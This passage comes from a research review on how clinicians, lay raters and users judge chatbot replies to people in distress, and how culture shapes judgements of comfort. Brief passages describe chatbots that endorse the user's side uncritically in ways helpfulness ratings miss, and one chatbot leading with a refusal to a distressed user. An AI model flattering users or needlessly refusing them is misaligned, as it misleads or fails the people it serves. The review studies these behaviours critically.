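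The trained raters also had trouble agreeing on endorsement. Their kappa was 0.40, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.64, even though Chi and colleagues had chosen replies that ranged from low to high endorsement, which normally makes agreement easier. The average lay score agreed with the average trained score about as well (0.41) as the two trained raters agreed with each other. Averaging favours the lay raters in that comparison, so it doesn't show that three members of the public are equal to a counsellor. But if the researchers had treated either trained rater's scores as the gold labels, the other rater would have looked fairly unreliable. Together with the disagreement among psychiatrists, this makes it hard to speak of a single clinical view of a reply that takes the user's side.

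The two judge models reached 0.63 and 0.65 against the trained average on endorsement, but averaging flatters them too, as Chi and colleagues warn.

### Whether lay raters miss endorsement or don't mind it

A lay rater who reports no endorsement may have overlooked the agreement, or may have noticed it and thought it fair. Chi and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by asking whether each behaviour was present and, separately, how helpful and desirable the reply was. The 12 missed instances therefore appear to be failures to notice.

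The questions about presence leave room for opinion, however. The full rubric, which the researchers simplified for lay raters, describes one kind of endorsement as agreeing "blindly" with unproven assumptions. A rater who finds the post convincing may read "he doesn't respect you" as a correct observation rather than blind agreement, and so record endorsement as absent despite having noticed the sentence.

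Raters also have to work out what the user believes before they can say whether a reply agrees with it. Suppose a chatbot tells the woman at work, "You're not selfish." If she privately fears that her sister is right, the reply disputes her self-blame and counts as reframing under the rubric. If she is sure that her sister is being unfair, the same reply agrees with her about who is to blame and counts as endorsement. Her message supports both readings, since she is crying but also writes that her sister always does this. Two careful counsellors could easily disagree, which may be one reason the trained raters agreed least here.

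Lay raters gave the default replies an average helpfulness score of 2.73 out of 4, compared with 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. The estimated difference between friend and therapist was 0.10 (90% interval −0.08 to 0.27), well inside the half-point margin that Chi and colleagues had set in advance as too small to matter. This is good evidence that people find the two roles about equally helpful, but weaker evidence that they don't mind endorsement, because the roles differed in endorsement by only about a third of a standard deviation and also differed in reframing. If people slightly disliked both being agreed with too readily and being corrected, the two effects could cancel out.

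A better test would use the scores Chi and colleagues already have. They could take the replies in which a lay rater reported endorsement and check whether that rater found them less helpful than the other replies. If not, the rater saw the endorsement and didn't mind it.

Raters may not always need to object to endorsement, which Chi and colleagues accept can be appropriate when other people have treated the user unfairly. A woman whose partner hits her, for example, doesn't need a chatbot to suggest that he may have been under stress. The 60% figure shows that developers can't rely on helpfulness scores to detect when a chatbot starts taking sides, and that training on those scores would do little to discourage it. But because the rubric leaves open whether a behaviour suits the person, the figure is not evidence that lay raters are poor judges of emotional appropriateness.

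### Recipients who rated their own conversations

The counsellors and the lay raters all judged replies to other people's messages. In *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) asked users to judge replies to their own. Over about four weeks, 109 employees of a large technology company held 695 conversations with one of four chatbots, whenever they wanted help with something. Before each conversation, they recorded their mood and how much empathy they wanted. Afterwards, they rated each of the chatbot's replies from "very poor" to "very good", overall and on seven dimensions, or marked it as not applicable.

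| Dimension | What the user judged | What drew a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Affective understanding | Did it recognise my feelings? | The user said that seven suggestions were overwhelming, and received three more |
| Cognitive understanding | Did it grasp my aims and point of view? | A usable fitness plan took four rounds of feedback |
| Response appropriateness | Did it adapt to me, including when to advise? | It went straight to solutions for trouble with a boss |
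| Prosocial expression | Did it show concern and a wish to help? | It told someone distressed about suing their own sister that it couldn't help |
| Interest | Was it curious about my experience? | It met a conflict with a close friend with a general list |
| Contextual understanding | Did it consider my circumstances? | It gave generic suggestions to someone who felt sad and perhaps depressed |
| Relational continuity | Did it remember and use what I'd said? | It twice wrote five paragraphs for a user who wanted a short blurb |

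The seven ratings were so closely correlated that Suh and colleagues averaged them into an overall score for each conversation. Of the replies that users rated on all seven dimensions, however, 8.4% got a good rating on one dimension and a poor rating on another.

Suh and colleagues found that conversations with at least one "poor" or "very poor" rating received much lower final empathy scores than those with none. The difference was 1.142 standard deviations. After they adjusted for the chatbot, the topic and the user's traits, it was 0.66 points on the five-point scale. However, the study did not randomly assign users to receive a bad reply, and the same person gave both ratings within minutes, so some of the gap may reflect conversations that were going badly throughout or users who were in a harsh mood. Even so, a benchmark that averages scores for isolated replies could badly underestimate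 how much one clumsy answer lowers a user's opinion of the whole conversation.

### Why transcripts are a poor guide to recipients' ratings

Some users wanted things they never mentioned. One marked replies down for not including videos. Another user was pleased by a routine disclaimer about simplified examples, and took it as a sign that the chatbot was considering the request from several angles. An onlooker would have been unlikely to guess either reaction, even with the full transcript.

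Users also differed from one another. In the model for the final empathy score, everything that Suh and colleagues had measured, such as topic, age and trust in AI, accounted for about 29% of the variance. Adding who gave the score raised this to about 50%. Some people evidently rate chatbots higher than others do for reasons the questionnaires didn't capture. The previous section described the same differences in leniency among psychiatrists.

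Suh and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to predict users' average ratings from 672 complete conversations. It chose the correct level out of five 48.7% of the time. Always guessing "very good" would have been right 47% of the time, since 314 of the conversations fell at that level. The model came within one level on 96% of conversations, but always guessing "good" would have done so on 97%. Its predictions did tend to be higher for conversations that users had rated higher, with a rank correlation of 0.37. A newer model might do better, but no model can reliably detect wishes that users leave out of the conversation.

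People may not do much better than the model. In Kumar and colleagues' study, recipients' ratings agreed only weakly with the crowd's and barely with the experts'.

SENSE-7 is limited as evidence about distress because only 30.4% of its conversations concerned personal issues, while 43.7% were information tasks such as writing or learning a skill. Its participants also worked in technology and mostly liked AI.

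### Users who couldn't tell which chatbot was empathetic

Recipients can also misjudge what a chatbot is doing. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) built three versions of a WhatsApp coach that encouraged people to exercise. One was instructed not to be empathetic, another kept its default behavior, and the third had a module based on how health professionals answer patients. Users switched to a different version each week for six weeks. Of the 33 people who started, only 13 provided enough data for the main analysis.

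Some users rated the non-empathetic coach as the most empathetic of the three. Average ratings rose as expected, from 4.62 for the non-empathetic version to 4.79 for the standard one and 4.96 for the empathetic one, but the differences weren't statistically significant. In interviews, many participants said they hadn't noticed any change between weeks. One "did not really care about it being empathetic", because the point was to walk more. These users, like the lay raters in the endorsement study, may have missed a difference or thought it unimportant.

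Li and colleagues argue that empathy helped people anyway. Users' intention to follow the advice rose faster with the empathetic coach than with the non-empathetic one, but the difference was only 0.011 points per day on a five-point scale, or less than a tenth of a point over a week. Average intention was lowest with the empathetic coach, and step counts didn't differ significantly between versions.

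Of the people who dropped out, half had last talked to the non-empathetic version, a third to the standard version and a sixth to the empathetic one. If those fractions refer to all 18 people who failed to finish, they represent nine, six and three people, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. Empathy could plausibly work without being noticed, but 13 people are too few to establish this.

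One participant liked the empathetic coach when her stress was manageable but found its reflective questions overwhelming when it wasn't, so her rating of the same reply would have depended on how stressed she was that day.

### The effect of an AI label

Recipients usually know that they are talking to a machine, and this changes how they respond to what it says. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,282 people, in which language models wrote replies to participants' own emotional situations. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants rated the supposedly human replies as more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them.

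The label mattered most for replies that stressed sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. Participants also gave lower ratings when they suspected that a "human" writer had used AI, although nobody had suggested this. According to Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing*, some people would wait days or weeks for a human reply when a chatbot could answer immediately.

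This effect should be treated as a bias only if raters are judging wording alone, in which case they shouldn't see the label. But raters are also judging fit, and "I really feel for you" may fit less well when the reader believes that nobody is feeling anything. The participants' emotions differed as well as their ratings, so the label affected how comforted they felt. Lay raters who don't know that a chatbot wrote the replies, like those in the study by Chi and colleagues, will probably overestimate how comforting its users find them.

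*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarises an earlier experiment in which AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but believing that a reply came from AI made them feel less heard. When the labels were accurate, the two effects roughly cancelled out. A review, *AI-Generated Empathy*, describes the same two effects. It adds that people still prefer human empathy even though they sometimes rate the AI's higher, which both the review and *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* call a paradox. A recipient who rates a reply highly may therefore not choose the same source again.

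Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Empathy*, found another split within recipients' judgements in 155 conversations about news articles, 96 of them with a chatbot. Users rated the chatbots as less empathetic than human partners but rated the conversations with them as better. One question asked whether the partner had "genuine empathy", and a person could reasonably answer no about a machine while liking everything it wrote. Users' beliefs about machines can't fully explain the lower empathy ratings, though, because GPT-4o also rated the chatbots as less empathetic, and the researchers hadn't told it which partners were chatbots.

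### Comfort now and distress later

The three claims to authority can only be tested fairly against something other than more ratings. Few of these studies offer that.

| Study | Whose situation | What the researchers recorded | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues | A stranger's | Behaviours present, helpfulness, desirability | On reading |
| *Empathy on Demand* | An imagined victim's | Feeling heard, confidence in coping | On reading |
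| Liu and colleagues | Nobody's (a news article) | Empathy, closeness, conversation quality | After the conversation |
| Suh and colleagues | The user's own | Empathy, mood, wish to use the chatbot again | After each conversation |
| Rubin and colleagues | The participant's own | Empathy, support, emotions | After the reply |
| Li and colleagues | The user's own exercise habits | Steps, intention, confidence, dropout | Over six weeks |

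The recipient is best placed to judge momentary comfort, since a person's report of feeling comforted is close to the outcome itself. The experiments by Rubin and colleagues come nearest to measuring it. *Empathy on Demand* is weaker evidence. In its second study, 431 people read about a case of verbal harassment, then rated replies by GPT-4o, lay people and mental-health professionals. They gave GPT-4o 5.25 out of 7 for emotional validation and the professionals 4.07. The paper calls these readers recipients, but the abuse was aimed at somebody else, so their scores measure which replies onlookers expect to comfort a victim.

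Suh and colleagues found that users who gave high empathy ratings were also more willing to use the chatbot again for the same task (a correlation of 0.60). Developers may care about repeat use, but it is a poor measure of benefit to users, because a chatbot that always takes the user's side could be very good at bringing people back.

None of the six studies recorded whether people later sought help, though clinicians' judgement ought to be most useful on that question. One of the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues worried that reassurance could delay treatment for years. Clinicians and recipients might also judge a referral differently. In SENSE-7, the chatbot told the user who was suing their sister that it could not help and that they should talk to a professional or someone they trusted. The user accepted the recommendation but hated that the reply led with a refusal.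 A clinician who checked only for a referral would have passed the reply. The clinician would also have needed the user's rating, because a person who feels rebuffed may be less likely to follow the advice.

None of the six measured distress weeks later, either. Chi and colleagues say they haven't shown that endorsement causes harm. Their concern rests on theory and on research about friends, and both give reason to take it seriously. But the clinicians' claim to know what helps over time is untested for chatbots until someone follows the people who receive endorsing replies. Lay onlookers have the weakest claim to judge on present evidence, because individual lay raters agree poorly with one another, don't know what the recipient wanted, and often don't know what the recipient knows about the source. They remain useful for estimating what strangers will broadly like.

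### Following people after the conversation

To decide between the claims, researchers would need to recruit people who want to talk about a real quarrel or disappointment, and leave out anyone in immediate danger. Everyone would know they were talking to a chatbot, and it would comfort them all with equal warmth. Half, chosen at random, would talk to a version that endorses their account of who is to blame, and the other half to a version that doesn't. The researchers would also randomise, within each half, whether the chatbot offers another way of seeing the events. Everyone would have several conversations over a month, since one reply is unlikely to change much.

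The recipients would rate each conversation straight away. Ten clinicians and ten lay raters would score the same transcripts without knowing which version they were reading. The panels should be the same size, since averaging more scores would give the larger one an advantage. One and three months later, the researchers would ask the recipients how distressed they were, whether they had sought help from a friend or a professional, how they were getting on with the person they had quarrelled with, and whether they were now glad of what the chatbot had told them.

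If endorsement raised later distress by a fifth of a standard deviation, the study would need about 400 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A study of that size would be expensive, but many trials of digital therapy are at least as large.

If the clinicians' scores best predicted later distress and help-seeking, developers would have good reason to let clinicians decide about endorsement, even where users rate it highly. If the lay panel predicted them equally well, paying for clinicians would be hard to justify. If the recipients' own immediate ratings were the best predictor, the fear that people enjoy what harms them would look exaggerated. Quite possibly, nobody's scores would predict much, and developers would then do better to measure outcomes directly than to argue about raters.

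The results could still conflict if endorsement made people feel clearly better that night but slightly worse three months later. Clinicians could tell the woman at work about that trade-off, but they have no special authority to judge how much that night's comfort is worth to her. Her sister might also have a view, though none of these studies would collect it.

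## How cultures differ in judging comfort between people

Raters from one country may prefer kinds of comfort that people elsewhere don't. Culture could change which of two comforting messages people judge better, or only how much better they judge it. Suppose three groups use a scale from 1 to 9 to score the replies to the woman crying at work.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
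| Feeling-first reply | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Brief practical reply | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Advice-first reply | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Groups 1 and 2 rank the replies in the same order, though Group 2 sees much less difference between them. Group 3 reverses the order. A developer could send Groups 1 and 2 the same reply, but Group 3 would need a different one. Because Group 2's preference is weaker, a drawback in the feeling-first reply, such as taking too long to read before a meeting, might be enough to change Group 2's mind but not Group 1's.

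### Chinese and American ratings of the same messages

Much of the research on this question concerns person-centredness, or how far a message acknowledges and legitimises the other person's feelings. *Explaining Cultural Differences in Evaluations of Emotional Support Behaviors* (Burleson and Mortenson, 2003) compared Chinese and American preferences and tested whether values and goals could explain any differences. According to Burleson's review from the same year, *The experience and effects of emotional support*, the participants were native-born Americans and Chinese students at an American university, and each group answered in its own language. They rated how good 27 comforting messages were and how appropriate 30 behaviours would be from a friend. The behaviours were of four kinds: solace (showing closeness and lifting the person's mood), solving the problem, escape (discouraging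 negative feelings) and dismissal (playing the problem down).

The Chinese and American students both rated highly person-centred messages above the rest, and both preferred solace and solving to escape and dismissal. But the Chinese students gave higher scores than the Americans to messages low in person-centredness, and somewhat lower scores to highly person-centred ones. They were also somewhat more tolerant of escape and dismissal. The two nationalities therefore resembled Groups 1 and 2. The kind of message accounted for more of the variation in scores than nationality did.

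Burleson suggests that Chinese people can take a friend's concern for granted, so they rely less than Americans do on the friend's exact words to judge whether the friend cares. If so, the Chinese students would judge clumsy messages less harshly and skilful ones less favourably than Americans would.

Burleson also reports a 1997 study he did with Samter, Whaley and Mortenson, in which three American ethnic groups rated comforting messages. Person-centredness accounted for 74% of the variance in European Americans' scores, 45% in Asian Americans' and 32% in African Americans'. Burleson takes this to mean that European Americans believe more strongly in talking about distressed feelings, but the lower percentages for the other two groups could have another cause.

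Suppose a group gives messages of low, moderate and high person-centredness average scores of 3, 5 and 7. The variance between these averages is 2.67. If the variance of individual scores around them is 0.94, person-centredness accounts for 2.67/3.61, or 74%, of the total variance. That share falls to 32% if the averages stay the same but the variance around them rises to 5.67. The group then values person-centredness just as much on average, but its members disagree more with each other. The share also falls to 32% if the group as a whole values person-centredness less, so that the averages move closer together, to about 4.2, 5 and 5.8, while the variance around them stays at 0.94.

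Agreement on the order is also weaker evidence of shared judgment than it seems, because the least person-centred messages are so harsh that almost anyone would rate them low. Culture could more easily change how people rank two decent messages.

### What helpers try to do

Burleson and Mortenson did find one reversal in how important people considered different goals when comforting a friend. The Americans put managing emotions above managing the problem, and the Chinese students did the opposite. Both groups considered avoidance the least important. According to Burleson, the Chinese students rated problem management substantially higher than the Americans did, but emotion management only marginally lower.

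Chinese participants ranked problem-solving first as a goal, while Burleson reports that both nationalities saw solace and highly person-centred messages as the most helpful emotional support. These findings are compatible, because choosing the most important goal is different from judging which messages give the best emotional support. Someone could think that the woman at work most needs to make peace with her mother, and still think that "that sounds really painful" is a kinder thing to say than "ring your mum tonight".

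In a 2001 study, Xu and Burleson asked married Chinese and American people how much they wanted five kinds of support from their spouses. Overall, participants wanted emotional support most. The Chinese participants wanted more information and more help with social connections than the Americans did, but no less emotional support.

The difference is clearer in the support people say they give. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *Culture and social support provision*, asked people about their social interactions in the past 24 hours. European Americans reported giving emotion-focused support more often than problem-focused support, whereas Japanese participants reported the opposite. In a second study, which used a questionnaire about a major difficulty faced by someone close to the participant, European Americans again gave more emotion-focused support.

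These results show that helpers behave differently, but not that recipients judge the help differently. The helpers may have been responding to different troubles. A helper may also offer a lift to the station because talking about feelings is embarrassing, even if both people would value the conversation more. So the habits Chen and colleagues found are only indirect evidence about which message a Japanese recipient would prefer.

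### German and American sympathy cards

A comparison of Germany and the United States comes closer to testing two decent messages against each other. In *Focusing on the negative*, Koopmann-Holm and Tsai (2014) examined how people in the two countries express sympathy. Their four studies included 525 students in total, according to *Stanford research*, a Stanford University news article about the paper. American sympathy cards had less negative and more positive content than German ones. A more negative card might be black and white and say "In deep sadness", while a more positive one might be colourful and say "Love lives on".

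Koopmann-Holm and Tsai explain the difference partly by avoided negative affect, which is how much a person wants not to feel bad. This is separate from how bad the person feels. A cheerful person, for example, may be willing to dwell on grief. American students wanted to avoid negative feelings more than German students did, and this wish had more influence than their actual feelings on how people expressed sympathy.

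In an experiment in Germany and the United States, some participants were in a "push negative away" condition and others in a "pull negative closer" condition. They then imagined that an acquaintance's father had just died and picked a card to send. In both countries, people in the first condition were less likely to choose a card with negative content. This is good evidence that a person's attitude to negative feelings can affect what sympathy they offer. It doesn't establish how much of the difference between Germans and Americans comes from that attitude, because the two countries also differ in their customs around death and in the cards on sale.

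People may send cards that they wouldn't especially want to receive. In *What constitutes a compassionate response?*, Koopmann-Holm, Bruchmann and colleagues (2021) therefore asked 152 Americans and 315 Germans how comforting it would be to receive various cards. Americans found the positive cards more comforting than Germans did and the negative cards less comforting. Differences in how much people wanted to avoid feeling bad accounted for part of this gap.

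This result compares the two nations' opinions of each kind of card, so it does not show which kind Germans prefer. Germans may prefer the negative cards, or both nations may prefer the positive ones, with Americans preferring them more strongly. The evidence for a reversal is better for the cards people send. *Compassion in Mexico and the United States*, a later paper, summarises earlier research as showing that people in the United States generally prefer to send uplifting cards and that the opposite is true in Germany.

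Koopmann-Holm and colleagues also had 118 Americans and 80 Germans repeatedly choose the images that most resembled a compassionate face, then used those choices to reconstruct the face each group had in mind. The Americans' compassionate face looked happier and less sad than the Germans'. The woman at work might receive two replies that both accept her tears. One adds that her mum surely knows she loves her, while the other focuses on how much the day has hurt. A coder could give both replies the same score for person-centredness, yet Americans and Germans might well disagree about which was more comforting.

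The German comparison also makes it hard to explain cultural differences by individualism alone. Germany and the United States are both Western, but their students differed in how much negative feeling they wanted comfort to contain. Researchers often contrast individualist Western countries, where people supposedly want to explore their own feelings, with collectivist Asian ones, where people supposedly put group harmony first, but that contrast doesn't account for this difference.

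### Religious comfort among American students

People in one country can also want different things from a comforting message. Samter, Morse and Whaley (2012), in *Do We Need to Put God into Emotional Support?*, recruited 197 students from two American universities, one traditionally African-American and one traditionally white. About 63% of the students were African-American and the rest were white. They imagined a close friend whose parents were separating, whose partner had left, or who had failed a test. For each situation, they rated nine religious and nine non-religious messages from 1 to 9 for sensitivity and effectiveness. In one message for the friend who failed the test, the speaker offered a few words of sympathy and then said, "You've just got to have faith". In the non-religious version, the speaker only said they were sorry.

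| | White students: religious | White students: non-religious | African-American students: religious | African-American students: non-religious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, low person-centredness | 3.59 | 3.68 | 4.10 | 3.99 |
| Sensitivity, moderate | 4.91 | 5.34 | 5.68 | 5.49 |
| Sensitivity, high | 5.61 | 6.04 | 6.33 | 5.97 |
| Effectiveness, low person-centredness | 3.67 | 4.02 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
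| Effectiveness, moderate | 4.29 | 5.12 | 5.51 | 5.43 |
| Effectiveness, high | 5.00 | 5.98 | 6.19 | 6.02 |

African-American students judged the religious messages more sensitive than the non-religious ones at moderate and high person-centredness, while white students judged them less sensitive. White students also rated the non-religious messages more effective. African-American students rated the religious ones slightly more effective, but that difference could easily be chance. Going by the published test statistics for highly person-centred messages, African-American students preferred the religious ones by about 0.35 standard deviations on sensitivity, and white students preferred the non-religious ones by about 0.65 on effectiveness.

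Both African-American and white students rated more person-centred messages higher, with or without religious content. African-American students rated a highly person-centred message that never mentioned God as more sensitive (5.97) than a moderately person-centred one with religious content (5.68). Religious content lowered white students' ratings more. They rated the highly person-centred religious messages about as effective (5.00) as the moderately person-centred non-religious ones (5.12).

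Samter and colleagues think their results probably mean researchers have defined person-centredness too narrowly, around what suits white people. Acknowledging a person's perspective could include acknowledging their faith. Someone who defends a single standard for all cultures could accept this, but raters would then need to know the beliefs of the person being comforted.

Familiar phrasing, however, may explain some of the preference that Samter and colleagues attribute to religion. African-American focus groups reviewed the religious messages and found the first drafts unrealistic, so the researchers rewrote them using the groups' suggestions. White focus groups reviewed the non-religious messages. Each ethnic group in the study therefore preferred the messages that students of the same ethnicity had approved.

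The study also did not replicate the 1997 result. After Samter and colleagues adjusted for how religious the students were, the two groups' ratings of the non-religious messages did not differ significantly. This is a reason to be cautious about the earlier claim that African-American students care less about person-centredness.

### Burdening others, and advice as care or intrusion

A question such as "What was it like when you heard what she'd said?" offers attention that some people find hard to accept. Someone who worries about burdening others may feel that every further sentence about their troubles takes up more of the listener's time. Researchers have proposed that this worry is one reason people in East Asia may be less comfortable asking for support. Burleson describes a related concern in collectivist cultures, where one person's distress may upset the whole group and focusing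 closely on that person's feelings may disturb its harmony. A helper might then try to restore the person's composure and spare them embarrassment, roughly as the brief reply about cold water and the meeting does.

Cultures also differ in how they judge advice. In a family whose members feel responsible for guiding one another, "Ring your mum tonight and apologise" may show that the speaker cares enough to take charge, and the recipient might be hurt not to receive such advice. Among people who think adults should run their own lives, the recipient would call the same sentence intrusive, since it may imply that she can't manage hers.

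Some qualities of good advice seem to appeal to people in both kinds of setting. In *Features and effects of advice in supportive interactions in two cultures*, 227 Chinese and 248 American students read about receiving advice from a friend. Both groups found the advice more effective when the friend explained why it would work and how to carry it out. The advice-first reply explains neither, so it might do badly even among people who welcome advice. This result is only about how advice is explained, so it doesn't settle whether unsolicited advice counts as care.

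These explanations can also conflict. A person who fears being a burden may dislike a long conversation about feelings, but may equally dislike being told to call a relative and start another one. A helper could not tell which consideration matters more to that person from knowing that they come from a collectivist country.

### Response styles and measurement equivalence

People from different countries may use a rating scale differently even when they have the same opinion. A response style is a habit of answering in a certain way whatever the question, such as agreeing readily or staying away from the ends of the scale. A simple version is:

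score = a + b × judgement

Here, a raises or lowers all of a person's scores, and b stretches or squeezes the gaps between them. If someone judges three messages to be 2, 5 and 8 but avoids the ends of the scale, with a at 2.5 and b at 0.5, the scores become 3.5, 5 and 6.5. This raises the worst message's score and lowers the best one's, which is how the Chinese students' scores differed from the Americans'. Burleson's explanation may be right, but avoiding the ends of the scale would produce the same pattern.

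To conclude from different scores that cultures judge comfort differently, researchers need measurement equivalence, meaning that people with the same judgement give the same score whichever group they belong to. Some claims require a higher degree of equivalence than others.

| Claim | What the groups must share |
|---|---|
| Both groups put the messages in the same order | The meaning of the messages and the question |
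| One group sees a smaller gap between the messages | The meaning, and the size of a scale point (b) |
| One group likes a particular message more | The meaning, the size of a scale point, and the starting level (a) |

Using only part of the scale can't reverse the order in which one person ranks messages, because they still give higher scores to the messages they prefer. Group averages are slightly less reliable, because people who use the ends of the scale can pull the averages towards their own preferences if their tastes are also unusual. Still, response styles are unlikely to explain the Chinese students' reversed goals or the African-American students' preference for religious messages. Researchers can largely avoid the problem by asking people to choose between messages, as Koopmann-Holm and Tsai did with the cards. The participants' later ratings of how comforting each card was are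 more open to doubt, because cautious scoring by Germans could have produced the same differences even if they too preferred the positive cards.

Translation can undermine even the claims about order. Burleson and Mortenson let people answer in their native languages, which is better than testing Chinese students' English, but a translated message may be stiffer or warmer than the original. Researchers often have a second translator translate the text back into the original language to catch mistakes. This will show if a message no longer mentions the missed birthday, but it may not reveal a change in tone.

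### Students abroad and people who don't fit their group

Most of these studies relied on students, who are younger and better educated than the general population. Burleson and Mortenson's Chinese participants had also chosen to study in the United States, and Burleson acknowledges that they may therefore have been unusually individualistic. This second limitation weakens the evidence for similarity more than the evidence for difference. If living in America made the students more American, people in China may disagree with Americans more than the study suggests, including about the order of the messages. The reversed goals are harder to dismiss because they appeared even among students who might have picked up American habits.

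Nationality and ethnicity are also poor measures of culture. In the study by Samter and colleagues, ethnicity overlapped with university, so a difference between the two campuses could look like a difference between ethnic groups. The researchers also asked students three questions about how religious they were. Adjusting for the answers reduced the gap between the groups' effectiveness ratings of highly person-centred religious messages from 1.19 to 0.80 points. Part of the apparent ethnic difference was therefore a difference in religious commitment, and a longer questionnaire might have explained more of it.

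People in one culture can also give different scores for different reasons. In *A Fluency of Feeling*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2006) aimed to separate a culture's shared norms about effective messages from people's motivation to give good support. A person may know what others consider comforting but have little interest in providing it.

Groups that clearly differ on average still overlap a great deal. In the study by Samter and colleagues, African-American students averaged 3.51 out of 5 for religiosity and white students 2.79, with standard deviations of about 1. If the scores followed a bell curve and one student were picked at random from each group, the white student would be more religious about three times in ten. Stanford University reports that Tsai advises counsellors to consider which emotions a patient values, and a counsellor who guessed this from the patient's nationality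 would often be wrong.

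## How cultures differ in judging supportive AI replies

Chatbot developers have to make some guesses in advance about what users in many countries value, whereas a counsellor who guesses wrongly about a client can notice and adjust. It would therefore help developers to know whether people from different cultures judge the same AI reply differently, but very few studies can show this. Most research on culture and AI support instead tests whether models write well for a particular culture or language.

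### What each design can show

Suppose Dutch raters give a chatbot's replies an average of 4.0 out of 5 for empathy, and Mexican raters give an average of 3.2. Each group read replies in its own language to people from its own country. The gap then has at least three possible causes. The model may write worse Spanish than Dutch, the Mexican messages may have been harder to answer, or Mexican raters may want different things from a comforting reply than Dutch raters do. Only the last is a cultural difference in judgement, and a habit of avoiding high scores among Mexican raters could produce the same gap.

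| Who rates what | What the ratings can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| People from several countries rate the same replies | Whether the countries judge them differently | Whether translation or response styles caused the gap |
| Raters from each culture judge replies to that culture's members | Which replies each culture's raters prefer | Whether the cultures would disagree about one reply |
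| One group compares adapted and unadapted replies | Whether the adaptation suits that group | Whether everyone else would like it too |
| Native speakers rate a model's replies in two languages | Whether the model writes worse in one of them | Whether the two languages' speakers have different standards |
| Several people from one language community rate the same replies | How much they disagree with each other | Whether other communities disagree less |

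A seven-country survey of use belongs in none of these rows, because it measures adoption and perceptions, not judgements of given replies.

### Five styles of the same reply

Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, recruited 24 raters, three each from the United States, India, China, Japan, Korea, the Netherlands, Mexico and Nigeria. The raters read the same 48 short conversations and, for each, picked the most appropriate of five replies that had the same content in different styles. In one conversation, a man tells a friend how failing an exam changed the way he studies. In the proud version, he boasts of a superior routine and expects to pass every future exam, while in the humble version, he says the failure reminded him to work harder.

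Everyone saw the same five replies, so differences in these choices can't be due to a model writing poorly for one country. Nigerian raters favoured insisting that others accept food and gifts, whatever the relationship between the speakers. American raters favoured more self-disclosure than raters from any other country, especially at work and in everyday encounters. Indian raters thought gratitude was more fitting at work than within the family.

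This is evidence that people from different countries expect different styles, but it isn't evidence about how they want a chatbot to comfort them. A language model wrote the conversations, but they are between friends, neighbours, spouses and colleagues in ordinary social situations, such as offering food or giving critical feedback.

Three people are also very few to represent a country. Havaldar and colleagues gave each country an accepted range of styles, from 0.674 standard deviations below its raters' mean to 0.674 above it. If tastes follow a bell curve, this range covers the middle half of the country's population, so the other half would prefer a style outside it. If two of the three raters choose style 1 and the third chooses style 5, the range runs from about 0.8 to 3.9. After rounding, styles 1 to 4 count as correct, including three that nobody chose, while the third rater's choice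 counts as wrong.

Havaldar and colleagues then asked five language models to choose a style for each country. On average, the models' choices fell within the accepted range 64% of the time for the United States and the Netherlands, but only 49% for India. The researchers conclude that models adapt best to Western norms. They may be right, but the width of the ranges also affects the scores. A model that guessed at random would score 20% on conversations where all three raters chose the same style, and 60% where the range covered three styles. If the Indian raters agreed with each other more closely than the American raters did, the models would tend to score lower for India even if they adapted equally well to both countries.

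### Raters who judged replies for their own culture

Liu, Arnaout and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored Emotional LLM-Supporter*, studied replies to people in distress. Their dataset, CultureCare, contains 462 Reddit posts connected with Arabic, Chinese, German or Jewish culture. Annotators from the same culture marked each post's cultural references, such as a remark that a broken engagement is a major embarrassment in the writer's community. Three fairly small language models then answered the posts under five different instructions.

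For each of three models, two raters from each of four cultures compared replies to 30 posts from their own culture. They picked the best for emotional support and the best for cultural awareness, which gave 12 winners on each question, one for each combination of culture and model.

| Instruction to the model | Wins for emotional support | Wins for cultural awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as an ordinary Reddit user | 0 | 0 |
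| Answer as someone from the poster's culture | 0 | 0 |
| Follow guidelines for cross-cultural counselling | 3 | 0 |
| Use the cultural passages that annotators had marked | 5 | 4 |
| Combine the role-play, guidelines and marked passages | 4 | 8 |

Role-play alone never won. The models did better when the culturally important passages in the post were marked than when they were told only which culture the person came from. The combined instruction won most often for cultural awareness, but for emotional support it did no better than the marked passages alone. Raters can apparently find a reply more culturally aware without finding it more comforting. In ordinary use, no annotator would mark the relevant passages, so a chatbot would have to find them itself.

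These results can't show that the four cultures have different standards, because the Arabic raters never judged the replies to German posts, or vice versa. The same problem affects the empathy scores that annotators gave to the original human replies on Reddit, which averaged 3.27 out of 5 for Arabic posts, 3.18 for Jewish, 2.73 for German and 2.15 for Chinese. The Chinese annotators may have been stricter, or Chinese posters may have received colder replies. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may reflect cultural bias and recommend adding annotators from outside each culture, which would help to tell these explanations apart.

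In another comparison, three raters per culture chose the best model, and an extra rater broke ties. Ties occurred in 13.33% of cases for emotional support and 5% for cultural awareness. Liu and colleagues infer from this that cultural awareness is less subjective. Three people choosing among three models at random would all choose differently about 22% of the time, so 13.33% is a sign of rather weak agreement on emotional support, even among people from the same culture.

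In an earlier preprint of the paper, by Liu, Arnaout and colleagues (2025), the Arabic and German raters preferred Aya-Expanse-8B for emotional support, while the Chinese and Jewish raters preferred Llama-3.1-8B. This split may not reflect a difference in taste, because the groups read replies to different posts, and each model may write better for some cultures than for others.

### One added sentence for Chinese American caregivers

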